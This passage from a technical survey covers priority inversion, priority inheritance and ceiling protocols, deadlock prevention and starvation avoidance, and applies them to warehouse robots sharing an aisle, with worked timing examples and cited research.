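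Since *R*ᵢ is on both sides, the engineer starts with *C*ᵢ + *B*ᵢ, substitutes this value for *R*ᵢ on the right-hand side, and repeats this with each new result until the result stops changing.

Suppose the three tasks on robot A's computer have these values in milliseconds, and each has to finish before its next run is due:

- **H:** *C* = 2, *T* = 10
- **M:** *C* = 6, *T* = 20
- **L:** *C* = 4, *T* = 50, and it holds the lock for 3

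In the worst case, L takes the lock just before H and M become ready. Without inheritance, H waits 6 milliseconds for M and 3 for L, then runs for 2, so it finishes after 11 milliseconds and misses its deadline of 10. With inheritance, *B* for H is 3 milliseconds and nothing has higher priority than H, so *R* = 2 + 3 = 5 milliseconds.

| Time in milliseconds | Without inheritance | With inheritance |
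|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | M runs | L runs at H's priority and releases the lock |
| 3 to 5 | M runs | H runs and finishes |
| 5 to 6 | M finishes | M runs |
| 6 to 9 | L runs and releases the lock | M runs |
| 9 to 11 | H runs and finishes 1 millisecond late | M runs until 10, when H's next run starts |

M's blocking time is also 3 milliseconds, because L may be running at H's priority. The calculation for M starts with 6 + 3 = 9. One run of H can start in that time, which gives 6 + 3 + 2 = 11. Two runs of H can start within 11 milliseconds, which gives 6 + 3 + 4 = 13. Repeating the calculation gives 13 again, so M meets its deadline of 20 milliseconds.

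No task has a lower priority than L, so its blocking time is zero. Starting with 4, the calculation gives 4 + 2 + 6 = 12, then 4 + 4 + 6 = 14, and repeating it gives 14 again. This is within L's deadline of 50, so all three tasks finish in time.

The priority ceiling protocol gives the same results here, because there is only one lock. L could hold the lock for up to 8 milliseconds without making H miss its deadline.

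Sha and colleagues use the same terms in their test for deadlines. In one of their examples, a task needs 40 units of processor time every 150 units and may be blocked for 30. A more urgent task needs 40 units every 100, so it can run twice within the 150. The first task then finishes after 40 + 30 + 80 = 150 units, exactly at its deadline, and any further blocking could make it late.

### The mistake in the 1990 proof

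Under the rule Sha and colleagues published, a task that leaves a critical section returns to the priority it had when it entered. Yodaiken (2004) points out in *Against priority inheritance* that this can bring priority inversion back.

Suppose L takes lock X and then, while still holding it, lock Y. H asks for X, so L inherits H's priority. L then releases Y and returns to the low priority it had when it took Y. But L still holds X, and H is still waiting for it. M can now interrupt L again and delay H for as long as M runs.

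A footnote in the 1990 paper describes a task that drops to a lower priority in this way while still holding the outer lock. The proof omits the case where a more urgent task is waiting for that lock, so the bounds for basic inheritance do not hold for the rule as published.

In *Priority Inheritance Protocol Proved Correct*, Zhang, Urban and Wu (2012) fix the rule and prove the new version correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Under the new rule, a task's current priority is the highest among its own and those of all tasks waiting for it, directly or through other tasks. When L releases Y, H is still waiting, so L keeps H's priority until it releases X, then returns to its own.

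The proof applies to the most urgent task at any given moment. As long as no more urgent task appears, from then on that task is either running or waiting for a task that already held or was waiting for a lock at that moment, so tasks that arrive later cannot add to its wait. The number of possible blockers is finite, so the wait ends if each of them releases its locks in a finite time.

The proof covers only one processor and assumes that programmers prevent deadlock. It shows that inheritance is correct no matter which waiting task gets a lock next, so a designer can choose that order for other reasons.

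### Whether to use inheritance at all

Yodaiken objects even to a correct version of inheritance. When critical sections are nested, H may have to wait for all the critical sections in a chain, and adding an apparently unrelated task can lengthen the chain. Some waits also have no identifiable owner. If L is waiting for data from a channel that several tasks might write to, the operating system cannot determine which of them should inherit H's priority.

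Inheritance also takes time, because the system has to stop H, raise L's priority, run L, and switch back to H. For a short critical section, Yodaiken would prevent all interruptions until it ends. H then waits no longer than the longest critical section of any less urgent task.

Yodaiken mainly argues that a system that needs priority inheritance has too many tasks competing for the same resources. A designer could remove the competition, for example by giving one writer and five readers ten copies of a table to share. If each reader holds at most one copy, the writer can always safely overwrite at least five.

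Locke (2002), in *Priority Inheritance*, replied to an earlier version of the paper, accepting most of its technical points but rejecting its conclusion. Inheritance need not add any overhead when no other task is waiting for the lock, and the designer does not have to list every task that might use it. Locke prefers ceilings when locks are nested and only the worst case matters. The commonly used version of ceilings is simpler than the 1990 protocol because a task runs at the lock's ceiling as soon as it takes the lock.

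Locke's company, TimeSys, sold a real-time version of Linux that included inheritance, while Yodaiken's company sold one whose core did not. In a test that Locke reports, switching on inheritance reduced the largest timing error of a regular task on a heavily loaded computer from 76,492 to 52 microseconds. The test shows how much inheritance can help, but did not compare it with ceilings or with a design that needed fewer locks.

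Yodaiken (2005), in *Priority Inheritance*, replied that even proper implementations are fragile and inefficient, and quoted Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as saying "Friends don't let friends use priority inheritance". The Linux developer Paul McKenney, whom Yodaiken (2006) quotes, thought that inheritance worked reasonably well for locks that only one task can hold at a time, but was hard to implement for locks that many readers can share.

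A safety monitor must respond in time even in the worst case, so priority ceilings or short uninterrupted critical sections are the better choice for a known set of tasks on one processor. Priority inheritance is more useful when the designer cannot know in advance which tasks will share a lock.

Even then, inheritance works only if a higher priority lets the blocking task get what it is waiting for. *SuperPass* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested inheritance on an Android phone with 16 popular apps, measuring how long less urgent tasks blocked the one that responds to the user's touch. Inheritance reduced the 99.9th percentile of these delays by only 15.6 per cent on average.

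The main reason was that Android's scheduler also tries to share the processor fairly, so a task may still have to wait for the processor after its priority has risen. At the 99.9th percentile, tasks waited up to 183 milliseconds for the processor, while their critical sections took at most 171 microseconds. Another reason was that up to 24 tasks could hold a shared lock at once as readers, and the version of priority inheritance tested did not raise readers' priority. Li and colleagues' own method gives blocking tasks the processor immediately and tracks a limited number of readers. It reduced the same delays by 72 per cent.

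### When each agent has its own processor

A robot's monitor normally runs on that robot's own computer, so the results for a single processor do not apply directly. *Multiprocessor Real-Time Locking Protocols* (Brandenburg, 2019) explains why priority inheritance can fail when each processor has its own scheduler.

Suppose task L runs on one processor and holds a lock that task W, on another processor, needs. A more urgent task U then interrupts L. L inherits W's priority, but U's is higher, so U keeps running. W must wait for U to finish, even though U does not use the lock and W may be the most urgent task on its own processor. Brandenburg and Bastoni, in *The Case for Migratory Priority Inheritance in Linux*, find the same problem in Linux when some tasks cannot run on every processor.

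The difficulty arises because the two schedulers' priorities are not on a common scale. Robots from two companies have the same problem if each company ranks its own fleet. A late parcel may be rank 1 in one fleet while a leaking battery is rank 3 in the other.

Priority boosting is the most common of the remedies Brandenburg describes. It ranks every task that holds a shared lock above all tasks that do not. This is simple, but it delays urgent tasks even when no other task is waiting for the lock. A milder version gives lock holders a priority above most tasks but below a few very short, urgent ones.

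Another remedy, allocation inheritance, lets the blocking task use the waiting task's processor. L would move to W's processor and finish its critical section there, so U would not have to stop. Moving a task between processors takes time and makes the operating system more complicated.

Even with these remedies, the worst-case wait is longer than on one processor. If tasks on *m* processors request the same lock at once, the last to get it waits for *m* − 1 critical sections under any protocol. Serving the tasks in order of arrival, without interrupting any critical section, guarantees that no task waits for more than that many. Serving them by priority shortens the wait for the most urgent task, but a steady stream of urgent requests can delay the others indefinitely.

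Nested locks make the bound much worse. If tasks hold up to *d* locks at a time and wait for each in order of arrival, the worst-case wait can grow in proportion to *m*^*d*. With ten processors and two levels of locks, the wait is on the order of 100 critical sections. A designer can avoid this by using a single lock for all the resources that a task may need at the same time, but then fewer tasks can work at once.

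### Lending a rank to the robot in the aisle

Suppose only one robot may use the aisle at a time. The inversion in the warehouse then works like the one on the processor, with A, B and C taking the places of H, M and L respectively. A waits at the west end while C drives east towards the exit, which B keeps crossing.

C inherits A's priority by broadcasting A's rank as its own until it has left the aisle and cleared the exit. B's monitor then has to keep B out of C's way. C's monitor still enforces the same speed limits and safe distances, because a higher rank doesn't improve C's braking. Some path planners have also adopted priority inheritance.

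C should calculate its inherited rank by the repaired rule. If C leaves the aisle but still blocks a corridor that another urgent robot needs, it should keep that robot's rank instead of dropping back to its own. If a person is standing in the exit, C's rank makes no difference because, as with Yodaiken's waits that have no owner, there is no robot to which C could pass A's priority.

Inheritance cannot make C drive faster either. If A requests the aisle just after C has entered, C needs 10 seconds to drive 20 metres at 2 metres per second. B has time to clear the exit before C arrives, so A is blocked for about 10 seconds. The designer could shorten this, much as a programmer would shorten a critical section, by adding a passing bay halfway along the aisle, which C could reach in about 5 seconds.

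Message delay matters more when C is already waiting at the exit. Suppose C needs 2 seconds to pull out and B needs 4 seconds to cross the opening. If B received the new rank and stopped instantly, C would be out in 2 seconds. But the message takes half a second to take effect, and by then B may be too close to stop. If so, A has to wait 0.5 + 4 + 2 = 6.5 seconds.

Sha and colleagues also require the change of priority to be indivisible, meaning that no other task can act halfway through it. An operating system can ensure this on one processor. Between robots, the change depends on two messages, one carrying A's rank to C and then one carrying C's new rank to B. If either message is lost, B may keep crossing, and the bound no longer holds.

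Priority boosting is more robust, because C's higher rank does not depend on a message from A. *Distributed Collision-free Protocol for AGVs in Industrial Environments* (Marino, Fagiolini and Pallottino, 2011) uses a rule of this kind for automated factory vehicles. A vehicle in a corridor or doorway has maximum priority, so no other vehicle can enter until it leaves. The vehicle that has waited longest goes next. In the warehouse, boosting would sometimes delay B unnecessarily, because C would outrank B at the exit even if no agent were waiting for the aisle.

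Marino and colleagues' model sets each vehicle's speed directly, so a vehicle can stop instantly. A designer using their rule with real robots would have to add stopping distances.

Allocation inheritance also has a physical equivalent. If B has broken down in the east exit, A can move away from the west end and let C back out that way. C can reverse at only half a metre per second, so this works best when C is near the west end. Backing out takes 8 seconds from 4 metres inside and 36 seconds from 18 metres.

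The ceiling protocol carries over less well. If A may use every aisle in the warehouse, every aisle has A's rank as its ceiling. While one robot was in any aisle, no other robot could enter an empty one. This rule causes little delay on a single processor, where only one task runs at a time anyway, but in a warehouse it would leave most aisles empty.

Without that rule, A may have to wait once for each aisle on its route, because a different robot may be using each one. The designer has to either add up these waits or let A reserve several aisles together, which keeps the other robots out of them for longer.

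A central computer could rank the requests and grant each aisle to one robot at a time, but every robot would then have to send a request and wait for an answer, even when the aisle was empty. Brandenburg describes a protocol by Rhee and Martin (1995) in which such a computer can withdraw a grant when a more urgent request arrives, if the first task has not started its critical section. A robot's grant has to become final earlier, at the last point where the robot can still stop outside the aisle. At full speed, that point is 3 metres from the entrance.

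All these bounds assume that the holder of a resource eventually releases it. A programmer can estimate how long L needs the table, but a robot's time in the aisle is harder to predict because the robot may slow down for a person, drop its load or break down. The designer therefore needs a limit on how long a robot may stay in the aisle and a way to remove one that exceeds it. A's blocking time must include the time it takes to detect and remove a stalled robot.

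## Ruling out deadlock

In a deadlock, no agent in the group ever releases what the others need, so even the highest-ranked agent waits forever and no limit on waiting times holds.

*System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) lists four conditions that must all hold for programs to deadlock over shared resources. A designer can therefore rule out this kind of deadlock by making any one of them impossible.

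We can apply the conditions to the warehouse by treating the aisle as two halves with room for one robot each. A is in the west half, B is in the east half, and each needs the half the other occupies.

| Condition | In the aisle | How to break it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can use a resource | Each half has room for one robot | Widen the aisle or add a passing bay | Floor space |
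| Hold and wait: agents keep what they have while they wait for more | A stays in the west half while it waits for the east half | Make each robot reserve the whole aisle before it enters | Reserved floor stands empty |
| No preemption: nobody can take a resource from its holder | Neither robot has to leave | Make the lower-ranked robot back out | Time, and a clear path behind the robot |
| Circular wait: the agents wait for one another in a circle | A waits for B, and B waits for A | Make all robots reserve resources in the same order | Robots reserve some floor before they need it |

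Ranking A above B breaks none of these conditions unless the rank obliges B to back out.

Hold and wait is harder to remove for robots than for programs, because a program can wait without holding anything, while a robot always occupies the floor under it. Suppose A has reserved the whole aisle and B is waiting right outside the east exit. A drives through and stops in front of B. Each robot now holds the space the other needs. To prevent this, A's reservation has to include a free place beyond the exit.

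### Reserving in a fixed order

The designer can prevent circular waiting by numbering all the resources and letting an agent request only resources numbered higher than any it already holds.

Suppose A is waiting for a resource that B holds. B can wait only for a higher-numbered resource, say one that C holds, and C only for one numbered higher still. A cannot hold that last resource, because the rule forbids waiting for a resource while holding a higher-numbered one. The same argument rules out a circle of any length, because the numbers would have to keep rising and still return to where they started.

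In the aisle, let the west half be number 1 and the east half number 2. A can enter the west half and then request the east half. B reaches the east half before the west half, but it must reserve the west half by radio before it may reserve the east half and drive in, so it stays outside while A is in the west half. When B gets both halves, it holds the west half for about 5 seconds before it arrives there.

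All the robots must use the same numbering. If one company numbers the halves from the west and another from the east, A and B can each reserve the half they count as first and meet in the middle again.

A fixed order is awkward on a floor where one-way aisles form loops, because a vehicle going round a loop must at some point move from a higher number to a lower one. *OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) handles these floors by refusing only the moves that would complete a deadlock. For example, if each stretch of aisle between two crossings holds two vehicles, eight vehicles can fill the four sides of a block, with each front vehicle waiting for space on the next side. None can move unless one changes its route.

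Before a vehicle enters a stretch, OpenRing checks whether the vehicle would take the last free place there. If so, OpenRing finds the next stretch on the route of the front vehicle there. If that stretch is also full, it does the same for the front vehicle on that one, and so on. The move is safe if this chain reaches an exit, a stretch with room, or the place the entering vehicle is about to leave. If the chain returns to the stretch the vehicle is trying to enter, OpenRing refuses the move. It checks changes of route in the same way.

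The method needs at least two places on every stretch and a separate lane for each direction, so it would not work for A and B in an aisle that robots use both ways.

### Neighbours who take turns

Numbering every resource in advance suits a building with one owner. In *The Drinking Philosophers Problem*, Chandy and Misra (1984) instead rank each agent only against its neighbours, and the ranks change as the agents take turns.

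They build on the dining philosophers, an older puzzle that researchers now also give to language-model agents. Philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork first, each waits for ever for the right one.

In Chandy and Misra's solution, every fork is either clean or dirty:

1. A hungry philosopher asks the neighbours for any missing forks.
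2. A philosopher who receives a request finishes eating if necessary, then cleans a dirty fork and hands it over. A hungry philosopher keeps a clean fork until after the meal.
3. Eating makes all of a philosopher's forks dirty.

Each fork records which of the two neighbours sharing it ranks higher. The holder ranks higher if the fork is clean, and the other neighbour does if it is dirty. The ranking changes only when a philosopher eats, which puts that philosopher below all of their neighbours. Cleaning a fork and handing it over does not change the ranking.

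At the start, all the forks are dirty, and the designer places them so that the ranking contains no cycle. Eating changes only the ranks between the eater and their neighbours, and leaves the eater outranking none of them. A meal therefore cannot create a cycle, because every philosopher in a cycle outranks a neighbour. Without a cycle, some hungry philosopher always outranks every hungry neighbour and can collect all the forks they need.

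In the drinking version, neighbours also share bottles, and a philosopher may need different bottles each time. Philosophers use the forks only to settle disputes over bottles. When a neighbour asks a philosopher for a bottle, the philosopher keeps it only if they need it and either are already drinking or hold the fork the two share. Neighbours who need different bottles can drink at the same time.

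For the warehouse robots, each pair would share one bottle, which represents permission to use the aisle, and a robot would need both of its bottles to go in. If the ranking starts as A, B, C and all three want the aisle, A goes first and drops to the bottom, so the ranking becomes B, C, A.

The algorithm assumes that every message arrives, that every philosopher eventually finishes drinking, and that neighbours are fixed. Robots, however, keep meeting new neighbours. Suppose C outranks B and B outranks A when A and C first come into radio range. Ranking A above C would create a cycle, but A and C may not know about each other's arrangements with B. Cai and colleagues adapt this algorithm for a driving protocol. They avoid the problem by comparing numbers such as token counts, though their proof of progress also requires sparse traffic.

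### Yielding only to an action that can happen

A different approach ranks actions instead of agents. In *Algorithms for Synthesizing Priorities in Component-based Systems*, Cheng, Bensalem and colleagues (2011) model a system as components that take part in joint actions. An action is possible if every component involved is ready for it. A possible action may run if no higher-priority action is also possible.

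Adding priorities of this kind cannot create a new deadlock, as long as they contain no cycle. In any state where some action is possible, at least one possible action has no other possible action above it, because the number of actions is finite and the priorities have no cycle. That action may run, so the system is not stuck.

Avoiding deadlock depends on yielding only to actions that can happen. If A outranks B and needs to enter the aisle, but B is blocking the entrance, A cannot enter, so Cheng and colleagues' rule lets B go ahead. If the rule instead made B yield whenever A needed the aisle, even when A could not enter, B would wait for A while A waited for B to move, and the ranking would cause a deadlock.

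Lin and colleagues describe the same failure between vehicles at crossings. If a planner fixes the order of passage, one crossing may hold vehicle B until vehicle A has passed, while another holds A until B has passed. Both vehicles wait, even though there is room on every stretch of aisle. OpenRing therefore makes each order expire, after 10 seconds in the experiments. The crossing then admits whichever vehicle is ready and passes the safety check. In simulations on eight floors, three planners deadlocked in 80 of 126 runs when their orders were binding, but never when they used OpenRing's checks and expiring orders.

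Priorities that create no new deadlocks may still leave existing ones. When A and B are nose to nose, neither can move forward, so there is no available action to prioritize. Cheng and colleagues therefore also search for priorities that keep the system out of such states. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadlocks to find the last states where the system can still avoid them, then gives the action that avoids deadlock priority over the one that leads to it. Finding a suitable set of priorities is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large system.

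In theory, two priorities would be enough to prevent deadlock in the aisle. A's move from the west half to the east half would outrank B's entry, and B's move from the east half to the west half would outrank A's entry. If A enters first, it can immediately move to the east half, so B has to stay out.

But robot A takes 5 seconds to drive through the west half. If its monitor reports the next move as possible only when A reaches the middle, B has nothing to yield to during those 5 seconds and drives into the east half. To prevent this, A would have to reserve the east half as well, so the designer still needs rules for holding resources.

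The model also assumes that only one action happens at a time, but A and B could enter from opposite ends in the same second. *Distributed Priority Synthesis and its Applications* (Cheng, Bensalem and colleagues, 2011) gives each component its own controller, and the controllers send one another their intended next moves. Any component with a high-priority action must be able to inform every component that might have to yield to it. In one example, four processors each need two of four memory banks and can deadlock without priorities. If two processors are about to take the same bank, the controllers still have to agree which one goes ahead. The paper assumes that they do and suggests a voting algorithm for reaching agreement.

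This assumption fails if messages can be lost. When B hears nothing from A, it cannot tell whether A is about to enter the aisle. If B goes ahead, both robots may enter, and if B waits, it may wait for a robot that has broken down.

### Two safety filters that both choose to stop

Robots can also deadlock without reserving anything. Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a function *h* of the robots' state that is zero or more when the state is safe. The filter permits only commands for which

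d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The closer *h* gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. Among the permitted commands, the filter selects the one closest to what the robot's controller requested.

*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) analyzes what happens when two robots with such filters meet head-on. It uses *h* = *D*² − *D*ₛ², where *D* is the distance between the robots and *D*ₛ is the distance they must keep. Each robot is responsible for half of the avoidance, so it may approach the other at a speed of at most *γ*(*D*² − *D*ₛ²)/(4*D*).

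Suppose *D*ₛ is 1 metre and *γ* is 1 per second. At 3 metres apart, each robot may approach at up to 0.67 metres per second. At 2 metres the limit is 0.38, at 1.1 metres it is 0.05, and at 1 metre it is zero.

Each robot could safely move aside, but its filter outputs the permitted command closest to the controller's request. The controller requests full speed straight ahead, so the closest permitted command is to go straight ahead more slowly. Any sideways movement would take the command further from the request. Each filter therefore keeps reducing the speed until the closest permitted command is to stop. The controllers keep requesting full speed ahead, so the robots stay there.

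Grover and colleagues prove that deadlock always happens if two robots and their goals are on one line and each robot's goal is beyond the other robot. The proof holds for every controller strength, so strengthening one robot's controller does not help. They prove the same for three identical robots that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and have to cross to the opposite side. In each case, the pull towards a robot's goal exactly balances the push from its neighbours.

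Such exact symmetry is rare in open space. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) found that wheeled robots deadlocked only when their bodies were perfectly aligned. This alignment was so hard to produce in the laboratory that the experiments started with the robots already deadlocked. In an aisle, however, the racks force the robots into alignment.

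*Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (2024) proves that, for a wide range of controllers, the number and location of unwanted standstills depend on which states count as safe, so choosing a different barrier function for the same safe states does not remove or move them. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that some of these standstills are stable, so a system returns to them after a small push. Others are saddle points, which the system leaves after a small push in the right direction.

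Checking that the filters have a safe action in common does not rule out deadlock either, since that action may be to stop. Sah and Keshavan's feasibility reserve measures how much room the filters have, but they state that their guarantee does not cover deadlock.

### Escape rules and how many robots they cover

The simplest way to escape a deadlock is a small random push. Grover and colleagues reject this in their 2019 paper because the filter that caused the deadlock then takes over again and may cause another. The push can also violate the safety limit.

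They propose a manoeuvre in which the robots detect the deadlock, rotate around each other at exactly the required distance until they have swapped places, and then drive to their goals. They write out the proof for two robots, call the extension to three trivial, and leave four or more for future work. The number of possible deadlocked arrangements grows quickly, from 4 with three robots to 18 with four in their simulations.

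Turning to one side is simpler, because if A and B both turn right, they pass each other without having to agree on anything. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) describes a version for pairs of real robots, which turn away from each other for 100 time steps. The turn command still passes through the safety filter. *Using Circulation to Mitigate Spurious Equilibria in Control Barrier Function* (2023) builds the turn into the filter by making a robot circulate around an obstacle, and proves that the robot can then stand still only under two specified conditions. But *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) reports that even with a filter that has no unwanted standstills, a robot can circle endlessly near a concave obstacle instead of reaching its goal.

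Robots can't make any of these turns in an aisle one robot wide. Other rules change only the robots' speeds, which suits robots whose paths cross. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) predicts a deadlock from the angle between two robots' relative position and relative velocity. This angle is close to zero when the robots are about to meet symmetrically. The analysis covers two robots at nearly equal speeds. In the most symmetric case, one of them has to slow down or speed up by a factor of at least two.

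Rostomyan and colleagues prove that robots at a crossing, however many there are, cannot all remain stopped before it if two conditions hold. Their central controller gives each pair of robots two numbers, one for each direction of yielding. The first condition is that one robot's number is positive and larger than the other's in every pair it belongs to. The second is that every robot's ordinary controller requests acceleration from rest. The central controller would then make at least one of the stopped robots accelerate.

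The preferences do not fix the order in which the robots cross. In a simulation with two robots, the preferred robot broke down 10 metres from the centre of the crossing, and the other went first. The proof rules out only standstills in which no robot has yet cleared the crossing, so with three robots, the last two could still get stuck after the first has left. A designer could address this by choosing numbers that give every remaining group a preferred robot and applying the result again to that group.

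*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) describes a method that needs neither a central controller nor messages between robots. Each robot has a decision value that raises its speed when positive and lowers it when negative. The value constantly decays towards zero, while the robot's estimate of which robot will arrive first pushes it up or down.

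If A is due to arrive slightly before B, A speeds up and B slows down. This widens the gap between their arrival times, which strengthens the evidence that A should go first. As the danger of collision grows, the robots give this evidence more weight, until the feedback becomes stronger than the decay. From then on, a tie is unstable, and even a tiny difference grows until it determines which robot goes first.

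Sinhmar and colleagues prove that any finite number of robots will avoid deadlock and livelock if they start with some small asymmetry, the leading robot can keep moving, and their paths cross at an angle. The proof excludes head-on meetings like the one in the aisle, because the robots cannot resolve them by changing speed and need a new path.

### Prevention or forced release

A designer can detect deadlocks instead of preventing them, then force one agent to release what it holds. If only one agent at a time can use each resource, a computer can find deadlocks by recording which agent is waiting for which and looking for a circle of agents, each waiting for the next. Speed alone is a poor test for deadlock, because a robot that has stopped for a person is also stationary and short of its goal.

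Suppose A and B meet in the middle of the aisle. B needs 20 seconds to back out 10 metres at half a metre per second, plus the time to detect the deadlock. If B had waited outside, A would have driven through in only about 10 seconds. Detection is worth considering when robots rarely meet and reservations would often delay them unnecessarily.

Preventing deadlock does not necessarily reduce throughput. Lin and colleagues compared OpenRing with its planner alone, without the checks and expiring orders, on two simulated floors. OpenRing delivered 49 vehicles a minute and the planner alone delivered 46. When many vehicles stopped unexpectedly and position reports arrived late, the rates were 41 and 34. OpenRing had no deadlocks in 48 runs, while the planner alone had 6.

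They also prove an upper limit on traffic for any method that never leaves a vehicle stranded in a crossing, no matter how many vehicles stop in the aisles. If a stretch of aisle holds two vehicles and takes 10 seconds to drive through, at most one vehicle every 5 seconds can pass through it on average. A method that relies on every vehicle keeping to its timetable can exceed this limit, but one unexpected stop may leave a vehicle blocking a crossing.

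A forced release is an action, so the monitor has to check it like any other. If C has followed B into the aisle, B cannot back out until C does. The rank also has to determine which robot leaves, to avoid a livelock. Age-based rules can prevent the same robot from losing every time.

Deleting a reservation is unsafe if the robot is still in the reserved space. Suppose A stalls in the aisle and its reservation expires after a minute. If the computer then gives the aisle to B, B drives in and relies on its own sensors to avoid A. The reservation should end only when A has left or a sensor has confirmed that the aisle is empty.

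Taking a lock away from a software task can leave its work unfinished. If the task is halfway through updating a table, the computer must first restore the old table or let the update finish. It can do neither for an agent that has sent one of two linked payments and is waiting for permission to send the other, so the agent needs both permissions before it sends either payment.

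## Ruling out starvation

A scheme without deadlock always lets some agent move, but a particular agent may still never get a turn.

Suppose the warehouse robots reserve the whole aisle before entering it, together with a free place beyond the exit. The ranking is fixed, with A first, B second and C last. Each trip through the aisle takes 10 seconds, and A and B then each spend 10 seconds loading or unloading before they request the aisle again. They take turns, with one driving through while the other loads or unloads. Whenever the aisle becomes free, either A or B has a request waiting, and both outrank C, so C waits for ever even though the robots never collide and the aisle is never idle.

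Starvation does not occur under a slightly lighter workload, so a test on a quiet day would miss the fault. If loading took 12 seconds, the aisle would be empty for 2 seconds after B left, and C could drive in.

### Bounded waiting

A scheme has bounded waiting if there is a fixed limit on how many times other agents can go ahead of an agent that has made a request. A first-come, first-served queue has this property. When C joins the queue, at most one robot is in the aisle and one other is waiting. If A or B comes back, it joins behind C. C therefore waits for at most two turns, or 20 seconds if every robot leaves the aisle within 10 seconds.

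A guarantee that C "eventually" gets through is weaker than a limit on how long it waits. Suppose the robots draw lots each time the aisle becomes free, and C has an even chance against one rival. C will eventually get in with probability 1, but its wait has no upper bound, and about once in a thousand times it loses ten draws in a row.

### Older requests first

A single queue is not enough when each agent needs several resources and takes them one at a time. Databases have this problem because a transaction, a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all, may lock many records as it runs. *System Level Concurrency Control for Distributed Database System* (Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis, 2009; first published in 1978) introduced two rules, wait-die and wound-wait, that settle such conflicts by age.

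Linux offers both rules, and *Wound/Wait Deadlock-Proof Mutex Design*, in the kernel documentation, explains why. A job for a graphics processor may need to lock many blocks of memory, and the application determines the order in which the job lists them, so the kernel cannot rely on every job locking them in the same order. Instead, each job takes a numbered ticket from a shared counter, and a lower number means an older job.

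| Situation | Wait-die | Wound-wait |
|---|---|---|
| An older job needs a lock that a younger job holds | The older job waits | The younger job releases its locks and starts again |
| A younger job needs a lock that an older job holds | The younger job releases its locks and starts again | The younger job waits |

Under wait-die, jobs wait only for younger jobs, and under wound-wait, they wait only for older ones. A circle of waiting jobs would need at least one wait in each direction, so neither rule can cause deadlock.

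To prevent starvation as well, a job must keep its original ticket when it restarts. New jobs get higher numbers, so the group of older jobs can only shrink. Once they have all finished, the job is the oldest, and neither rule can make it restart. If it took a new ticket at every attempt, it would be the youngest each time and could keep losing forever.

According to the documentation, wound-wait usually causes fewer restarts, but recovering from each one takes more work. It recommends wound-wait when few jobs compete at once and restarts are worth avoiding.

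Two details of the Linux version are useful for robots. First, a job told to give way does so only if it meets competition for another lock, so a job that already has everything it needs can finish. Second, after giving way, a job waits for the lock it could not get, without holding any others, instead of retrying repeatedly.

Suppose C is driving through the aisle and has reserved all of it when an older robot requests it. Backing out would waste time, so C carries on to the exit. If C has reserved only the west half and another robot is in the east half, C backs out. It then waits outside for the east half, with no part of the aisle reserved.

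### First come, first served without a queue

*Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management* (Au, Shahidi and Stone, 2011) studies a road junction where self-driving cars book their passage by radio. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time, speed and lanes to a computer called the intersection manager. The manager divides the junction into tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If no earlier booking needs the same tile at the same time, it grants the request. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car has to ask again.

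This policy is called "first come, first served", but it has no queue, so a rejected car has no claim to the next opening. A car on a side road may be rejected every time it asks because a car on the busy main road has already booked a tile it needs.

In the improved policy, the manager collects requests and processes them in batches, every half second in the experiments. It orders each batch by a cost, *aw*ᵇ, where *w* is how long a car has waited and *a* and *b* are positive constants. The cost rises with *w* whatever the constants, so the car that has waited longest comes first.

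A car can still starve when each batch is ordered by age, because cars in earlier batches may already have booked the tiles it needs. Au and colleagues therefore add locking. When a car's cost passes a threshold, the manager grants no booking that crosses that car's path until that car has its own booking. In the experiments, *a* was 1, *b* was 2 and the threshold was 700, so a car's request became locked after √700 seconds, about 26.5 seconds.

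The appendix to Au's (2011) *Enforcing Liveness in Autonomous Traffic Management* proves that, with locking, every car that keeps requesting a booking eventually gets one. A waiting car's cost grows until its request locks, only finitely many cars have a higher cost, and each batch gives a booking to at least one locked car. The theorem does not establish bounded waiting, so a designer who wants a bound also has to limit how many cars can be ahead of a waiting car.

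The simulations compared the two policies at a junction of a main road and a side road, with 100 one-hour runs for each setting. Cars on the main road were delayed most under first come, first served, contrary to the example that motivated the work. Only the first car in each lane could request a booking, and one car from the side road could hold up several lanes of the main road. With 540 cars an hour in each lane of the side road and heavy traffic on the main road, batches with locking cut the average delay by a factor of about 3.6 but slightly increased delays on the side road.

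When both roads were equally busy, the two policies performed about the same. The results are average delays, so they do not show the longest time any car waited, which is what matters for starvation.

Fair junctions do not guarantee progress across a whole road network, because cars can still deadlock around a ring of streets. Au and colleagues prove that every car reaches its destination under four conditions:

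- Every car follows a fixed, finite route.
- Every junction eventually gives the right of way to a car that keeps asking for a free place.
- A car that keeps competing for a place eventually wins it.
- No ring of mutually blocking cars ever forms.

The last condition is an assumption, so a designer needs a separate method to prevent deadlock. Au and colleagues also prove a version for cars that can change their routes. This version allows rings to form, as long as no group of cars ever has every useful next place for each car occupied by another car in the group.

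### An enforcer on every agent

Raju and colleagues come closest to a priority scheme for safety monitors, with onboard enforcers that reroute agents according to a changing ranking. Agents that are close together, or connected through a chain of neighbours, form a communication group and share their next *ℓ* steps, where *ℓ* is the lookahead. If their paths conflict, the lowest-ranked agent involved replans first. Its enforcer looks for a path to the same destination that arrives at most a set number of steps late. It searches a map with a separate copy of every cell for each future time step, where cells are closed at the times higher-ranked agents plan to occupy them.

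If a conflict remains, the next agent up the ranking replans, and so on. In one example, a blue, a green and a red agent are all about to enter the same cell. Blue ranks lowest and changes its path first, then green does the same, and red carries on as planned.

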